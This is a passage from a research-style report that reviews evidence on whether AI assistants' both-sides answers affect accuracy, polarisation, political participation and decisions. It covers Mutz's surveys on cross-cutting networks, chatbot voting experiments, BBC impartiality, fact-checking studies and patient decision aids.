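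The table applies the same calculation to all three experiments. The final column shows how often a single adviser would have to be right for people to judge more accurately with its case alone than with both cases.

| Experiment | People's accuracy with both cases | With a single adviser that is right | With a single adviser that is wrong | Adviser accuracy at which the formats tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
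| Si and colleagues | 73% when the adviser was right, 56% when it was wrong | 87% | 35% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | 68% when the answer was right, 53% when it was wrong | 74% | 42% | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% overall | 84% | 37% | 70% |

These thresholds are rough. The Si study had only 16 people in each group and the Palod study 25, and both used questions that participants would find hard to check. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable adviser as they treated these ones. They might instead learn to trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The calculation also ignores stated confidence. An adviser that said "I'm only 55% sure" when it was likely to be wrong might do less damage than these did.

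Even so, the thresholds indicate fairly clearly when showing both cases improves accuracy. A current assistant's answer on whether vaccines cause autism is far more reliable than any of the thresholds requires. Even specialists may be right little more than half the time on an open question about the effects of a new policy, so the opposing case is worth having there. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that a system show its own explanation when it is likely to be right and the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. This would require the assistant to identify its doubtful answers.

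### Whether opposing arguments drive people apart

All of this assumes that people weigh opposing arguments more or less fairly. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Each camp found the research that agreed with it more convincing, and both reported becoming surer of their original views. Psychologists usually call this uneven scrutiny *biased assimilation*. If this is the normal response, a both-sides answer could deepen public divisions by giving each side more arguments for its existing view.

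Two people's views can move further apart after they see the same evidence without either of them having reasoned badly. Two doctors who favour different diagnoses can each become more confident after seeing the same test result if they hold different beliefs about other things that affect what the result means. Likewise, a reader who trusts university economists and one who distrusts them may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same survey of economists. To bring these readers closer together, an assistant would have to address how reliable economists are, because adding more of their opinions would not help.

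People's reports of how their views have changed are also weaker evidence than measurements taken before and after. Rahman and colleagues took such measurements and found that people with sceptical and mainstream views on COVID-19 did not move further apart. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. However, debate's 4.7-point advantage over a lone adviser among sceptics was not statistically significant.

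This evidence is encouraging but limited. The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others before the debates, so the two groups evidently agreed on many of the claims. Someone may also change their mind about cloth masks but not about the government that recommended them. Carro's participants, many of whom corrected a mistake about an unfamiliar technology, were probably even less attached to their first answers.

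Some of the AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges did show biased assimilation. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about a topic, reading a debate generally pushed its answers further towards that belief. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true. A model instructed to hold a belief may not think like a committed voter, but the result counts against using simulated readers to predict how people will respond to a both-sides answer.

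Opposing arguments may probably leave many people's opinions unchanged. In *Search or Chat?*, 66.3% of the people who used a chatbot to learn about a debated topic ended with the same attitude they started with. They could still have learned why others disagree, and in a dispute about values that may be all an assistant should try to achieve.

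## Whether hearing the other side reduces political participation

Hearing opposing arguments can change whether a person acts on an opinion without changing the opinion itself. Someone who reads a good case for each side of a ballot measure may still prefer their original side, but feel less sure and leave that part of the ballot blank. If both-sides answers often have this effect, they could lower participation.

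In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet reported that American voters under conflicting influences put off deciding how to vote. Researchers called these influences cross-pressures, but most had dropped the idea by the late 1970s because later studies repeatedly failed to confirm it. Part of the trouble was that researchers would assume, for example, that a Catholic businessman felt pulled towards the Democrats by other Catholics and towards the Republicans by other businessmen, without knowing whether he discussed politics with any of them.

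Mutz (2002), in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, revived the idea by using surveys that asked people whom they talked to.

### Two surveys of political talk

Shortly before the 1996 presidential election, telephone interviewers asked 780 Americans to name up to three people with whom they discussed government, elections and politics. Respondents gave information on more than 1,700 discussion partners. For each partner, they answered five questions about whether that person had similar political views, which party and candidate the person favoured, whether the two shared views on most issues, and how often they disagreed. Mutz combined the answers and weighted them by how often the pair talked about politics, so a partner who supported the other party but rarely discussed politics with the respondent counted for little.

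Her other survey, from the 1992 election, measured cross-cutting exposure more crudely, by comparing only the respondent's choice of candidate with those of up to five partners. But it included more questions about what respondents had done in the campaign. Many of the partners also told researchers whom they supported, and their answers matched what respondents had said about them 78% of the time.

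In the 1992 survey, people with more cross-cutting exposure were less likely to vote for president or for Congress. They also took part in fewer campaign activities, such as donating money or putting up a sign, and decided later how to vote. In the 1996 survey, those with more exposure were less likely to say they intended to vote. All these differences remained when Mutz compared people with similar levels of political interest, party loyalty and education, so they don't arise simply because apathetic people have politically mixed friends.

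Surveys like these leave cause and effect uncertain. People who work on a campaign meet others who share their views, so activism could reduce cross-cutting exposure rather than the reverse. Mutz replies that this makes no sense for voting, because people don't make new friends by casting a ballot. That is a good answer to reverse causation, but some unmeasured trait could still produce both mixed networks and low turnout. For instance, people who have just moved to a new town might have mixed acquaintances and not yet have registered to vote. Mutz tried to address this by modelling how people come to have mixed networks, but the model predicted cross-cutting exposure too poorly to settle much.

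Her findings also apply to a particular kind of participation. In *Reflections on Hearing the Other Side, in Theory and in Practice* (2013), Mutz answers critics of *Hearing the Other Side*, the 2006 book where she developed the argument. By participation she had meant partisan advocacy, and she had used the measures already in her data. She doubts that she would have found the same pattern for joining a garden club, because gardening doesn't offend anyone.

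Some of Mutz's critics thought democracies could do with fewer partisan activists anyway. She disagreed, partly because partisans are usually the best-informed citizens. She also feared that if people who value social harmony left politics, candidates would come from a more extreme group.

### How ambivalence could keep people at home

One possible explanation for the pattern is ambivalence, which means seeing strong reasons both for and against the same option. People who hear good arguments from both sides may become unsure of their own position and so not participate.

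Mutz estimated ambivalence from each respondent's ratings of their two favourite candidates in a three-way race. If *a* and *b* are the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as the neutral midpoint, the formula is:

ambivalence = (|*a* − 5| + |*b* − 5|) / 2 − |*a* − *b*|

The first part is the average intensity of the person's feelings, measured as distance from neutral, and it raises the score. The second part is the gap between the two ratings, which lowers the score when the person has a clear preference.

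| Ratings of the two candidates | Average intensity | Gap | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 and 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gap alone is zero both for a voter who admires both candidates and for one who has no feelings about either. The formula gives the admirer a 4 and the indifferent voter a 0.

The last row shows that a voter who detests both candidates gets the same score as one who loves both, although their reasons for not voting would be quite different. The formula also misses mixed feelings about a single candidate. Someone who admires a candidate's economic plans but is appalled by her foreign policy might rate her at 5 and look indifferent. So the score measures the difficulty of choosing between two candidates more than ambivalence in the ordinary sense.

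People with higher ambivalence scores did participate less and decide later. But if ambivalence were the whole explanation, cross-cutting exposure should make no difference among equally ambivalent people. When Mutz controlled for ambivalence, the estimated effect of exposure shrank for all four outcomes she examined, but in most cases only slightly. It remained statistically significant for two outcomes and just missed the usual threshold for the other two. She concluded that ambivalence was at best a partial explanation.

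It is also unclear whether abstaining out of ambivalence is bad. As Mutz points out, few people would blame a citizen whose indecision comes from fully considering a difficult choice. A user who reads both cases on a rent-control measure, finds them equally strong and leaves the question blank has arguably behaved well. That judgment changes if the cases looked equally strong only because the assistant withheld how much evidence supported each.

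### How other people's opinions could keep people at home

Mutz's other explanation is *social accountability*, the pressure of answering to people who disagree with one another, which makes taking sides socially risky. A woman whose father and husband support rival candidates may know exactly whom she prefers and still not want a sign in the front garden. Mutz cites a laboratory experiment by Green, Visser and Tetlock, in which people who had to justify themselves to groups with conflicting views often passed the decision to someone else, postponed it or tried to get out of the situation.

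If social accountability matters, cross-cutting exposure should most discourage activities that bring people face to face with opponents. Mutz counted two activities in the 1992 survey as confrontational: trying to persuade someone how to vote, and working for a party or candidate. She counted giving money, displaying a sign or sticker, and going to meetings or rallies as non-confrontational. Rallies are social, but nearly everyone at a rally is on the same side.

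Exposure seemed to have a larger effect on the confrontational activities, but the difference was not statistically significant. The way activities were classified may partly explain this, since a garden sign shows a preference to every neighbour, including those who will dislike it. Mutz accepts that the test was not ideal.

Mutz's better evidence comes from comparing people who were more and less averse to conflict. The 1996 interviewers asked respondents whether they were sometimes reluctant to talk about politics because they disliked arguments, because it made enemies or because they worried what others would think. They also asked whether there were people respondents would rather not discuss politics with. Mutz used the answers to split the sample into two groups. In the more conflict-averse group, people with more cross-cutting exposure were considerably less likely to intend to vote.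 In the other group, exposure made practically no difference once she had accounted for ambivalence.

This fits the social explanation well, although the test covers only one outcome, an intention, in one survey. It is also odd that social pressure would affect voting, since people vote in private. Mutz suggests that people who admit to having voted can expect to be asked whom they voted for, and that some would rather abstain than answer or lie.

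Mutz also found that cross-cutting exposure went with greater ambivalence mainly among people who disliked conflict, which matters a good deal for assistants. If opposing arguments made people ambivalent by giving them new information, there is no obvious reason why this would happen mainly to people who dislike conflict. Mutz found no evidence that the information was responsible. She thinks disagreement among friends may itself produce ambivalence, or at least make people say they are torn.

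### Why the effect may not be general

Later researchers have often failed to find that cross-cutting exposure reduces participation. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation between exposure and participation was .002, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.04 to .05. Even at −.04, differences in exposure would account for only 0.16% of the variation in participation (.04 squared).

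Matthes and colleagues also found that the relationship did not depend on the topic, where people encountered opposing views, whether the participation was online or offline, or whether the researchers had used experiments or surveys. This is strong evidence against a large general effect. But an average near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. If disagreement discouraged people who dislike conflict and energised those who enjoy it, a study that included both could easily find no overall effect.

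Chen and Lin (2021), in *Cross-cutting and Like-minded Discussion on Social Media*, describe a case where opposing influences do seem to cancel out. In 2019 they surveyed 989 university students in Taipei about two disputes, a pilots' strike and a proposal that Taiwan's Olympic team should compete as "Taiwan" instead of "Chinese Taipei". Students rated from 1 to 4 how reasonable they found three arguments on each side. The researchers used a version of the same ambivalence formula, subtracting the gap between a student's ratings of the two sides from the average of those ratings. A student who found both sides entirely reasonable would score 4, and one who gave one side 4 and the other 1 would score −0.5.

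This measure is closer than Mutz's to what a both-sides answer might change. Such an answer is meant to make both positions look reasonable, so if it succeeds, it should raise the user's score.

Students who more often discussed politics with opponents on social media were more ambivalent, and more ambivalent students took part in fewer of seven online political activities, such as signing a petition. Each step up a four-point scale of how often students had such discussions was associated, through ambivalence, with 0.035 fewer activities on the Olympic question and 0.105 fewer on the strike. The rest of the relationship was positive, at 0.168 and 0.206 more activities, though neither figure was statistically significant. Together, the two parts come to 0.133 and 0.101 more activities. At face value, ambivalence slightly reduced participation, but students who discussed politics with opponents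 more often were no less active overall.

The link from discussion to inactivity through ambivalence also disappeared among students who considered the issue personally very important. Chen and Lin suggest that people who care about an issue have firmer attitudes, so opposing arguments unsettle them less. Because the students answered all the questions at the same time, the survey cannot show that discussion came before ambivalence, or ambivalence before inactivity.

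### Moderate disagreement and open argument

How strongly the other side disagrees may matter too. *The Virtue of Moderation* (Castro Herrero and Hopmann, 2017) studied turnout in 27 countries at the 2009 European Parliament elections. It estimated how far each person's politics were from those of the newspapers and television news they followed at least weekly. One measure compared the person's opinion of the national government with how favourably the outlets covered it. The other compared the person's position on a left–right scale with that of each outlet's audience.

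On both measures, the likelihood of voting rose with the distance between people's views and their news up to a point, then fell. When distance was measured by attitudes to the government, people at a moderate distance were about 5 percentage points more likely to vote than people whose news matched their views, and the likelihood at the greatest distance was 3 points below that peak. On the left–right measure, the differences were about 4 points and 2.5 points. People whose news was furthest from their views therefore appeared less likely to vote than those at a moderate distance, but no less likely than those whose news matched their views.

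The low end of the curve is less reliable than it looks, because the main analysis included people who followed no news, who may not participate for other reasons. Without them, the curve had the same shape but was statistically significant only on the left–right measure.

This also does not directly support both-sides answers, because a person can reach a moderate score either by following outlets that differ a little from their own views or by combining an outlet close to their views with one far from them. In a further analysis, Castro Herrero and Hopmann found that people who followed moderately distant outlets were more likely to vote than people who offset extremely distant outlets with closer ones. A both-sides answer that gives the strongest case for each position looks more like the second news diet. But Castro Herrero and Hopmann also cite Lilach Nir's study of political conversation,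 in which a mixture of support and opposition was good for participation, and only people who met nothing but opposition took part less. A both-sides answer contains some support for the user's side unless neither case represents the user's view.

What people do with opposing views also seems to matter. Choi (2021), in *Cross-Cutting Scanning, Integrating, and Interacting*, surveyed 933 Americans twice during the 2016 presidential campaign. She distinguished between coming across opposing posts on social media, comparing their arguments with one's own, and replying to them or joining a dispute. Only replying or disputing predicted participation, and people who did it more participated more. Comparing arguments, the closest of the three to reading a both-sides answer, had no significant association with participation. The link between arguing and participation may not be causal, because people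 who argue online may be the sort who would sign petitions and attend rallies anyway.

Some research suggests that opposing views can mobilise people, but it is hard to interpret. Castro Herrero and Hopmann describe an experiment by Wojcieszak and colleagues in which opposing news had no direct effect on people's intentions to participate, and only a marginal indirect effect through anger about the issue. An assistant's polite summary is unlikely to provoke anger. Castro Herrero and Hopmann also mention a study in which the arrival of Fox News on local cable networks in the United States raised turnout, especially in Democratic areas. The researchers thought that conservatives living in those areas accounted for at least part of the increase, so it may not show that opposing views mobilised Democrats.

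### The missing allies

Nir's result suggests that the harm may come less from having opponents than from having no allies. In *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, Mutz (2025) has since reached much the same conclusion about her own research. She repeated the 1996 survey before the 2020 election, asking the same questions in the same order.

The average number of people Americans named as partners for discussing politics rose from 1.66 to 2.01 in 2020, and the share who could not name any fell from 24% to 13%. Nearly all the growth came from partners who agreed with the respondent, while the number who disagreed hardly changed.

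The original index had combined agreement and disagreement in a single score for the balance of a person's network. Suppose Ann and Ben each discuss politics with one friend who supports the other party. Ann discusses politics with nobody else, but Ben also talks to two friends who share his views. They hear from the same number of opponents, yet Ann's network scores as far more cross-cutting. If Ann then votes less often than Ben, we cannot tell from the index whether her opponent discouraged her or Ben's allies encouraged him.

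When Mutz counted like-minded and opposing discussion partners separately, people with more like-minded partners were more likely to say they would vote, in both 1996 and 2020. The number of opposing partners had a negative but statistically insignificant relationship with voting. In 2020, having more like-minded partners also predicted participation in political activities beyond voting. Mutz writes that she had "fundamentally overlooked" how important like-minded partners were.

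Her old finding still holds in that the combined index predicted less voting in both years, but it no longer shows that opponents are the cause. Allies assure one another that they are right, agree on what the problems are and encourage one another to do something about them. A person surrounded by opponents lacks this support and may not vote even if the opponents have no effect. Opponents could still have some effect, since a statistically insignificant relationship is not necessarily zero. Mutz does not return to ambivalence or conflict aversion in the 2025 article, so it is also unclear whether conflict-averse people withdraw because opponents make them uncomfortable or because they have few allies.

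The 2020 study was not an experiment, so its result may arise because politically active people acquire like-minded friends. This objection applies at least as strongly to the new result as to the old one. Turnout rose from 52% in 1996 to over 66% in 2020 as networks became more like-minded, which fits the theory, but the United States changed in many other ways over those 24 years. Mutz argues that causation is not central to her point that high participation and tolerance of opponents do not easily coexist. But causation matters to a developer choosing a default, who needs to know what would happen if an assistant changed what people hear.

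More participation is not always better. In her earlier article, Mutz cites research on Weimar Germany, where clubs and associations drew people into political action but mostly kept them in separate camps. Hitler found his support in these tight, active groups, not among isolated individuals.

### What might carry over to an assistant

None of the research on discussion partners involved AI, so applying it to assistants requires inference. Social accountability should be considerably weaker with an assistant, because users don't risk a friendship by supporting a particular candidate and nobody else has to know about the conversation. The woman with the divided family still has to face her father and husband, but the assistant isn't a third person she has to placate. For people who dislike conflict, an assistant may be the most comfortable way to hear the other side. Some designs could bring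 back part of the pressure. The chatbot in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for example, spoke as a Democrat or a Republican, and users might find it more awkward to contradict than a neutral assistant.

Ambivalence could remain, since a user can be torn between two arguments whoever presents them. The evidence conflicts on how likely this is. In Mutz's surveys, ambivalence seemed to come from the social situation rather than the information, which suggests that an assistant would produce little of it. Chen and Lin's measure of ambivalence depended on how reasonable students found the arguments, which suggests that an assistant could produce some, but those students had been talking to other people too. If their result for issue importance carries over to assistants, a both-sides answer is more likely to put someone off voting on an obscure ballot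 measure, where voters have most reason to ask an assistant, than on an issue they have cared about for years.

Participation may depend more on whether the assistant replaces conversations with political allies. Someone might ask ChatGPT about an election instead of asking a like-minded friend who would have encouraged them to vote. They would lose that encouragement even if the answer did nothing to discourage them. They would also lose it if the assistant gave a weight-of-evidence answer or a calibrated position instead of both sides. If people consult the assistant but still talk to their friends, participation need not change much.

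There is probably not much replacement at present, because people seldom discuss politics with assistants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, only weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. On the chatbot platform that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

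Their experiment also shows that people encounter little disagreement from an assistant in ordinary use. For eight weeks, they had a chatbot argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Four in ten of those participants never saw these counterarguments. The others mostly saw a few sentences in a conversation about something else, far less disagreement than they would hear from a relative who regularly brings up politics. The experiment mainly measured attitudes, however, so it cannot show whether the chatbot affected anyone's willingness to vote.

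### Experiments with AI that measured participation

A few experiments have looked at participation directly. Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and assigned each person one of three ballot measures, including a proposal to raise the state's minimum wage to $18 an hour. Half could consult the official voter guide, which contains an impartial analysis, arguments for and against each measure, and rebuttals. The other half could question a chatbot that took its answers from the same guide.

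The chatbot made people better informed and apparently more curious. Its users answered 13.7 percentage points more of the harder factual questions correctly. They also spent 80% longer looking for answers to their own questions and were more likely to look up the other measures. But after the election, the groups showed no statistically significant difference in the share of people who said they had voted.

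That result does not rule out an effect of realistic size, because only 913 people answered the final survey. If about three-quarters of them voted, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than any of the differences in turnout that Castro Herrero and Hopmann found. The experiment also does not test the effect of balance, since both groups had the arguments from both sides. It does suggest that interest in a ballot measure does not automatically lead to voting.

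Another experiment, with 2,474 participants, had a more positive result. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), eligible voters in California and Texas who used a nonpartisan chatbot before the 2024 election reported higher intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the opposing party. The chatbot relied on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. This is modest evidence, because intentions are easier to change than behaviour. But not knowing what is on the ballot can also keep people from voting, and an assistant can help with that whether or not it gives a verdict.

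One-sided advocacy can have a much larger effect on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI trying to persuade people increased real petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. An assistant that presents both sides presumably loses most of this effect, as its developer intends. But it can fail to mobilise users without discouraging them, so a fair test of the both-sides default would compare it with other ways of informing people, not with a campaign.

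The petition experiments also found no correlation between how much the AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot infer the effect on participation from the many experiments that measure only opinions. They could test it by giving people who ask about a ballot measure either a both-sides answer or a weight-of-evidence answer, then checking turnout in public voting records. American records show whether a person voted but not how, so a follow-up survey would have to ask who skipped the measure itself. It could also ask whether participants had discussed the measure with anyone who shared their views.

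## What happens when advice ends without a verdict

People can lose interest in a dispute because they conclude that politicians or experts disagree and an ordinary person can't tell who is right, even if they don't feel ambivalent or worry about what their friends will think. A both-sides answer encourages this conclusion when it reports a disagreement about facts but leaves out the facts that would settle it.

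### Forty new hospitals

In September 2019 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, announced a programme to build 40 new hospitals. Jonathan Ashworth, the Labour Party's health spokesman, replied that the government was "just reconfiguring six". A few days later the fact-checking charity Full Fact used the government's own figures to explain the funding in *The government has given six hospitals money to upgrade buildings* (2019). Six hospitals would get £2.7 billion for building work by 2025. Another 21 hospital trusts would share £100 million to plan work at up to 38 more hospitals, but they had no money to build anything.

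Ashworth was therefore right about the number, but "reconfiguring" understated at least one of the six projects, because the initial plans for Whipps Cross in London included a new hospital on the existing site.

According to *Does the Political Context Shape How “Due Impartiality” is Interpreted?* (Hughes, Morani and colleagues, 2023), the BBC reported all this in two different ways. Its main evening television bulletin balanced Johnson's claim with a rebuttal from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Its fact-checking service concluded on the BBC website that the government was not building 40 new hospitals, but people who watched only the bulletin didn't hear that verdict. Other BBC programmes challenged the claim more directly. When Johnson repeated it in a televised interview, the presenter Fiona Bruce told him, "It is six, just so we're clear", and Full Fact's *BBC Question Time leaders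 special* confirms that she was right.

Hughes and colleagues analysed 967 cases in which BBC journalists dealt with a claim by a British or American party leader during the 2019 and 2020 elections. The journalists robustly challenged the Americans, but often reported British claims and counterclaims with little comment, especially on television. Lack of time or skill therefore probably doesn't explain the bulletin's caution. A broadcaster has more to fear from accusations of bias at home, and so does an AI developer whose government is also a customer.

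The BBC has since become somewhat bolder. In the 2024 election campaign, its political editor told viewers of the same bulletin that a Conservative claim about Labour's tax plans was "misleading" and "dubious". But Cushion's *Towards more assertive impartiality?* reports that the fact-checking service appeared in only six of 35 editions during the campaign.

Nobody could know in 2019 how many of the 40 hospitals in the dispute would eventually be built. By May 2024, six had opened and 18 more were under construction, according to a government statement quoted in Full Fact's *Experts say Government not on track to deliver 40 new hospitals*. An assistant answering in 2019 could have said plainly how many hospitals had construction funding and expressed much less certainty about how many would open.

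### Confidence that the truth can be found

The communication researcher Raymond Pingree tested how claim-and-rebuttal reporting affects readers' *epistemic political efficacy*, which is their confidence that they can find out what is true in politics. In the experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (2011), he gave 538 students one of four versions of a news story about an invented health care bill. In every version, opponents said the bill would cost far more than the estimated $200 million and that it duplicated Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Two versions left both disputes unresolved, while the other two added facts that showed which side was correct.

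The students then answered three questions about politics in general, such as whether they could work out the facts behind most political disputes if they wanted to. Among students interested in health care, those who had read a single unresolved story about one bill were less confident than those who had read a resolved one.

Since every student read about the disputes, the comparison doesn't show whether the unresolved stories lowered confidence or the resolved ones raised it. That may matter little to a developer choosing between the two kinds of answer, because the difference between them is the same either way. The consequences of doubt matter more. Pingree speculated that people who doubt they can find the truth may tune out of politics or become more tolerant of dishonest politicians, but he did not measure either.

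Higher confidence in finding the facts is also only useful if people are good at finding them. Users might feel capable mainly because an assistant has been giving them correct verdicts, and be no better at judging a claim without it. Still, reading the government's figures on hospital funding would have shown a voter that this kind of question has an answer and where to look for it.

### When a verdict makes some readers less confident

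A later experiment produced a less convenient result. *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod, 2014) again compared a story that left factual disputes unresolved with one that adjudicated them, meaning the reporter assessed the evidence and said which claims were true. According to the American Press Institute, 436 students read about a protest over labour and environmental issues, and half got three extra paragraphs that confirmed some of each side's claims and rejected others.

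Readers of the longer version held more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. They also rated it somewhat higher on scales from 0 to 10, giving it 5.64 for being unbiased and credible, compared with 5.23 for the version without the assessment, and 4.45 for satisfying their need for information, compared with 3.80. This is somewhat reassuring for reporters who fear that taking a position on the facts will make them look biased. However, the verdict here partly favored each side, and the protesters' supporters might have reacted worse to one that went entirely against the protesters.

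But among students less interested in the issues, the assessment reduced epistemic political efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could find facts, even though they had learned the facts it covered. A mixed verdict may have contributed, since readers who don't care about the subject have to keep track of which claims held up. It could also have shown them how much work checking takes.

The pattern has appeared more than once. Pingree, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Checking facts and fighting back*, review three experiments and conclude that fact-checking within a story raises efficacy when readers have moderate or high interest in the subject and can lower it when their interest is very low. People who ask an assistant a question have usually chosen the subject, so most of them should resemble the interested readers, though a student who has been assigned the subject may not.

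In their own study, Pingree and colleagues paid 1,187 American adults to use a news website for five days in June 2017 and let them choose what to read. They varied whether the site included 23 fact-checking stories and 12 opinion pieces defending journalism. Fact checks alone had no detectable effect on efficacy or trust in the media. When the site also carried the opinion pieces, fact checks raised both, and the effects did not differ between Republicans and Democrats.

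The researchers think that the opinion pieces helped readers see fact-checking as honest work instead of bias. If that is right, a verdict may do little for a user who suspects the assistant of taking sides, unless the assistant also gives them some reason to believe it, such as a source they can open. But the null result for fact checks alone is weak evidence. On average, people whose site included fact checks saw about four of the headlines and opened 0.54 of the stories, which means many of them read none.

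### Conflicting advice about health

People can ignore political disputes more easily than disputes about food, because everyone has to eat. The review *Conflicting health information* reports that 72% of American adults said they had medium or high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. Depending on the study, between 18% and 80% of patients had received conflicting information about their medicines.

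Researchers such as Rebekah Nagler distinguish two possible consequences of conflicting health advice. *Confusion* is uncertainty about what to eat or do, while *backlash* is a more general resentment of health advice and the scientists behind it. Backlash is more worrying because it could spread to advice that nobody seriously disputes. Someone who has read that coffee is both good and bad for the heart might start to ignore advice to eat vegetables.

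Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021) surveyed 676 people in Britain for *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*. Nearly 40% had encountered some or a lot of conflicting information about nutrition. People who had seen it on television and in online news were more confused. Backlash was higher among those who had heard it from health professionals, but lower among those who had seen it on social media and health websites.

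Perhaps people expect strangers on the internet to contradict one another and feel let down when doctors do. The survey can't establish this, or even that conflicting information causes confusion, because confused people may be more likely to notice and remember conflict. If expectations matter, an unexplained contradiction does more harm to an assistant that people treat as an expert than to one they treat as a search engine.

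*Why would I need more?* reports on British focus groups about protein, in which participants described something close to backlash. A 75-year-old woman complained that the same food could be healthy one year and deadly the next. The researchers link such changes in advice to mistrust and low motivation to engage with educational material. These are a few people's explanations of their own attitudes, but they suggest that the damage may outlast the question about eggs or protein.

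Some conflicts between sources are only apparent. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a paper on why people dislike conflicting information, defines such information as logically inconsistent claims. Its main example is COVID-19 vaccines, where some sources emphasised the scientific consensus that they worked and others emphasised rare adverse events. Those claims are compatible, since a vaccine can prevent many deaths and harm a few people. A both-sides answer that gave one paragraph to each would make them look like rival positions. An assistant could remove the conflict without taking a side by saying how often each outcome happens.

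### Why decision aids help people decide

Medicine also supplies the best evidence that people can be better off when nobody tells them what to choose. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website for people deciding about treatment or screening. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, an aid states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option (including doing nothing), and helps people work out what matters most to them.

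Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of these aids in 2024. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, combines 209 trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could be general information about the condition or no information.

| Outcome | People who used a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
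|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Indecision about personal values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Choosing an option that fits their informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
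| Regretting the decision | no significant difference | 22 |

The reviewers have high confidence in all these results except the one about choices fitting people's values, in which they have moderate confidence. Feeling uninformed and being undecided about one's values are both parts of what doctors call *decisional conflict*, roughly how uncertain and ill-equipped a patient feels when making a choice. Decision aids reduce this conflict, which suggests that hearing the case for each option is not enough to paralyse people.

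This is probably because a decision aid provides whatever answers the evidence supports before leaving the choice to the patient. Viewers of the hospitals bulletin were left with a question about government spending that they had no way to answer. With a good decision aid, the remaining question is about the patient's own preferences, which the patient is best placed to answer, and the aid offers some help with that too.

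But the trials don't show that withholding a recommendation helps, because they compared decision aids with usual care, not with the same information followed by a recommendation. Cochrane also describes decision aids as a supplement to seeing a clinician. A patient who reads one can still ask the surgeon what they would do, but someone who consults only an assistant may never get that chance.

### The knee operation again

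The patient from the start of this report has a knee that hurts but still works. An assistant could write, "Some surgeons say a new knee gives patients their lives back. Others warn that many patients are disappointed." The patient can't do much with this answer, because it leaves out how many patients are disappointed and what happens to people who put the operation off.

An answer modelled on a decision aid might say that, of 100 similar patients who have the operation, 80 have much less pain a year later, 18 notice little change and 2 suffer a serious complication, while of 100 who rely on exercise and painkillers, 30 have much less pain. It might also say that recovery from surgery takes about three months and that most people who wait can still have the operation later. These figures are invented, and a real assistant would have to find accurate ones for the patient's age and condition.

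With these numbers, surgery gives substantial relief to 50 more people in every 100, but it also causes two serious complications, and everyone needs three months to recover. A retired hill walker might accept that at once, while a self-employed roofer with no savings might wait until winter, when there is less work. They would agree on every fact and still choose differently, and the assistant could help each of them by asking what they most want to be able to do next year.

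Evidence from decisions about real operations is reasonably encouraging. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, by Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, combined 58 trials with 14,981 adults, including 14 trials on orthopaedic surgery. Decision support reduced decisional conflict by 0.29 standard deviations and increased knowledge by 0.32, both fairly small effects. Tools that patients used on their own improved knowledge more than those a clinician delivered, which is promising for AI assistants.

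Patients who received this support were about as likely to choose an invasive treatment as those who didn't (estimated ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04). So there is little sign that setting out the options generally discourages people from having surgery, although the effect varied with the type of operation. Cheng and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 48 of the trials, often because the trial researchers had not published their plans in advance.

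Advice without a verdict suits only some medical questions. Cheng and colleagues restricted their review to decisions in which no option is indisputably best for every patient. Suppose good trials had found that an operation relieved pain no better than a sham operation in which the surgeon only made the cuts. A table of its advantages and disadvantages would be false balance, and the assistant should say that the operation doesn't work. An assistant therefore has to judge the evidence before deciding that a choice depends on the patient's preferences.

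### What people learn from chatbots about politics

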